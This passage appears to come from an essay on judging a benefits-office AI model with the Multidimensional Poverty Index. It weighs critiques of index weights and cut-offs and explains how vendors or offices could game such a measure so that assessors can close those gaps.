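Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's director of research, objected to the Multidimensional Poverty Index as soon as it appeared, complaining that it adds up "apples and oranges" whose relative price is unknown (Ravallion 2010, *Guest Blog*). The index gave a child's death the same weight as having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and owning almost none of a list of household goods combined. He thought such judgements were sometimes necessary, but that governments should make them openly for a specific decision instead of hiding them in an index. He preferred to collect the best data on each dimension and keep the results separate.

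He also pointed out that the index can use only indicators from the same survey, even when better data exist elsewhere. That matters less to the benefits office, which interviews every participant anyway. But the complaint about trade-offs applies in full. Equal weights imply that losing the ability to reach a person is exactly as bad as losing the ability to appeal, and few claimants would agree.

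Alkire and Robles reply that avoiding weights doesn't avoid value judgements. An index "without weights" usually weights everything equally, and whoever chose the indicators has already decided what counts. They prefer to state the weights and test how much the results depend on them. Dashboards have the same problem, because a council that sees three rows improve and one get worse must still decide whether the decline matters more than the improvements. Ravallion is right that the decision shouldn't rest on a single index. In the benefits case, the number of people who lacked everything and the results for each group were far more informative than M0.

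In *Weights in multidimensional indices of wellbeing*, Decancq and Lugo (2013) compare eight ways to set weights. Some derive them from the data, some from judgements about what matters, and some from both. A capability doesn't become less important because many people lack it, but weights from the data can look neutral even when, for example, a formula gives less weight to common deprivations. In a related working paper, *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, they call for weights that are explicit enough for the public to examine, take account of the trade-offs they create, and respect people's own preferences.

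At the benefits office, claimants who had lost appeals could help propose the weights, as could other claimants and people who never managed to lodge a claim. The elected council could then adopt the weights and answer for the choice. Neither the vendor nor the manager whose budget depends on closing the telephone line should have a vote. Where the law sets a standard, such as a deadline for appeals, the threshold should follow it.

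Alkire and Foster treat k as a value judgement too. They suggest counting people who lack even one thing if each deprivation is a serious human rights abuse and the data are reliable. Even that cut-off, k = 1, which includes everyone with a deprivation, wouldn't have protected claimants without a smartphone. Nobody in the trial lacked exactly one capability, so M0 is the same at k = 1 as at k = 2, and the assistant comes out ahead. One person's gain can still cancel another's loss at the lower cut-off, and only the separate limits for each group prevent that.

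Alkire and Foster also allow k to be set to fit a budget, so that it picks out as many people as a programme can afford to help. That is reasonable for distributing grants, but it would be a bad way to judge a system because the standard would get easier to meet whenever money was short.

Whoever chooses the thresholds, weights, cut-off, groups and margins should publish them before the trial begins. Otherwise, after seeing the results, the vendor can choose k = 2 and a union that opposes the assistant can choose k = 3. The plan should also list the alternatives the assessor will try. For the Multidimensional Poverty Index, researchers checked comparisons between countries at every cut-off from 0.2 to 0.4 of the total weight. They also tried giving half the weight to health, to education or to living standards. The rankings of 109 countries changed little, with a Kendall rank correlation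 of about 0.9. Alkire and colleagues say in one place that this means about 80 per cent of pairs stayed in the same order, but their own formula gives about 95 per cent.

The plan must say in advance what happens if the alternatives disagree, because an assessor who waits for the results will always find a reason to prefer one of the answers. In that case, the city could reasonably make no claim about overall improvement and base its decision on the limits for each group and on the separate capabilities.

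### How a vendor could game the measure

Suppose the contract pays the vendor for reducing M0 at k = 2. A claimant who lacks two of the four capabilities adds 0.5 to the total before the city divides by the number of people. If the vendor restores one of them, she drops below the cut-off and adds nothing. A claimant who lacks all four adds 1, and if the vendor restores one, she still adds 0.75. The vendor therefore earns twice as much for restoring one capability to the claimant who lacks two as it does for restoring one to the claimant who lacks four.

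At k = 1 each restored capability is worth 0.25, whoever gets it. A contract should therefore use k = 1 for payments, even if the city reports other cut-offs. That removes the reward for avoiding the worst-off claimants, although they may still cost more to help. The city could add a condition that it pays nothing if the number of people lacking all four capabilities rises.

An office can game a threshold in a similar way. If claimants must be able to reach a person within two working days, the office can delay every call until the second afternoon, including calls it used to answer at once. Nobody crosses the threshold, so M0 doesn't change. The assessor can detect this by reporting the typical waiting time alongside the share who wait too long.

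A vendor could also improve claimants' answers without improving their options. For example, if the assistant ended every conversation with "Remember, you can challenge any decision", more claimants would tell the interviewer that they could. A practical task would be harder to manipulate if the assessor changed the letters each time and the vendor didn't know which ones the interviewers would use.

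The easiest way to game the assessment is to run a small trial, so the rule requires the city to show that any loss is within the margin. If the rule instead blocked a system only when the evidence of harm was statistically significant, a vendor would do best to collect very little evidence. With 20 people without a smartphone in each half, a rise from 60 to 75 per cent would have an interval from −14 to +44 points, which includes zero, so the assistant would pass. Under the actual rule, a small trial makes it harder for the system to pass, which gives the vendor a reason to want a larger one.

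### What a small organisation can afford

If an interview with a practical task costs €30, the city's first trial costs €60,000, or €1.50 for each of its 40,000 claimants. A charity that advises 300 people could interview all of them for €9,000, but that is €30 a client. With 150 people in each half, a fall from 40 to 30 per cent would have an interval from about −21 to +1 percentage points, so the charity still couldn't rule out chance.

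The charity would do better to telephone the people most likely to lose out than to calculate M0, since there are often few enough of them. If 60 of the 300 clients have no smartphone, the charity can ring each of them a month after the change and ask whether they can still get advice and, if not, what stopped them. If 15 can't, the charity knows who they are and can help each of them without needing a confidence interval.

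Such calls will reveal lost options but can't prove that the assistant caused a general improvement. To test for that, charities that use the same product could pool their clients. Twenty charities with 100 participants each would match the size of the city's trial. Each would still need to check its own conversion factors, because a product that works in nineteen towns may fail in one where most people speak a dialect. The vendor could help pay, as long as it didn't choose the participants or analyse the answers.

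A method that takes only a few hours, such as the Human Impact Scorecard, can help a charity choose which product to buy, but it won't identify the clients who drop out afterwards. The cheapest protection is to keep the old service running while people try the new one. A charity that can't afford even to telephone its clients should keep its phone line open so that they can report that the assistant doesn't work.
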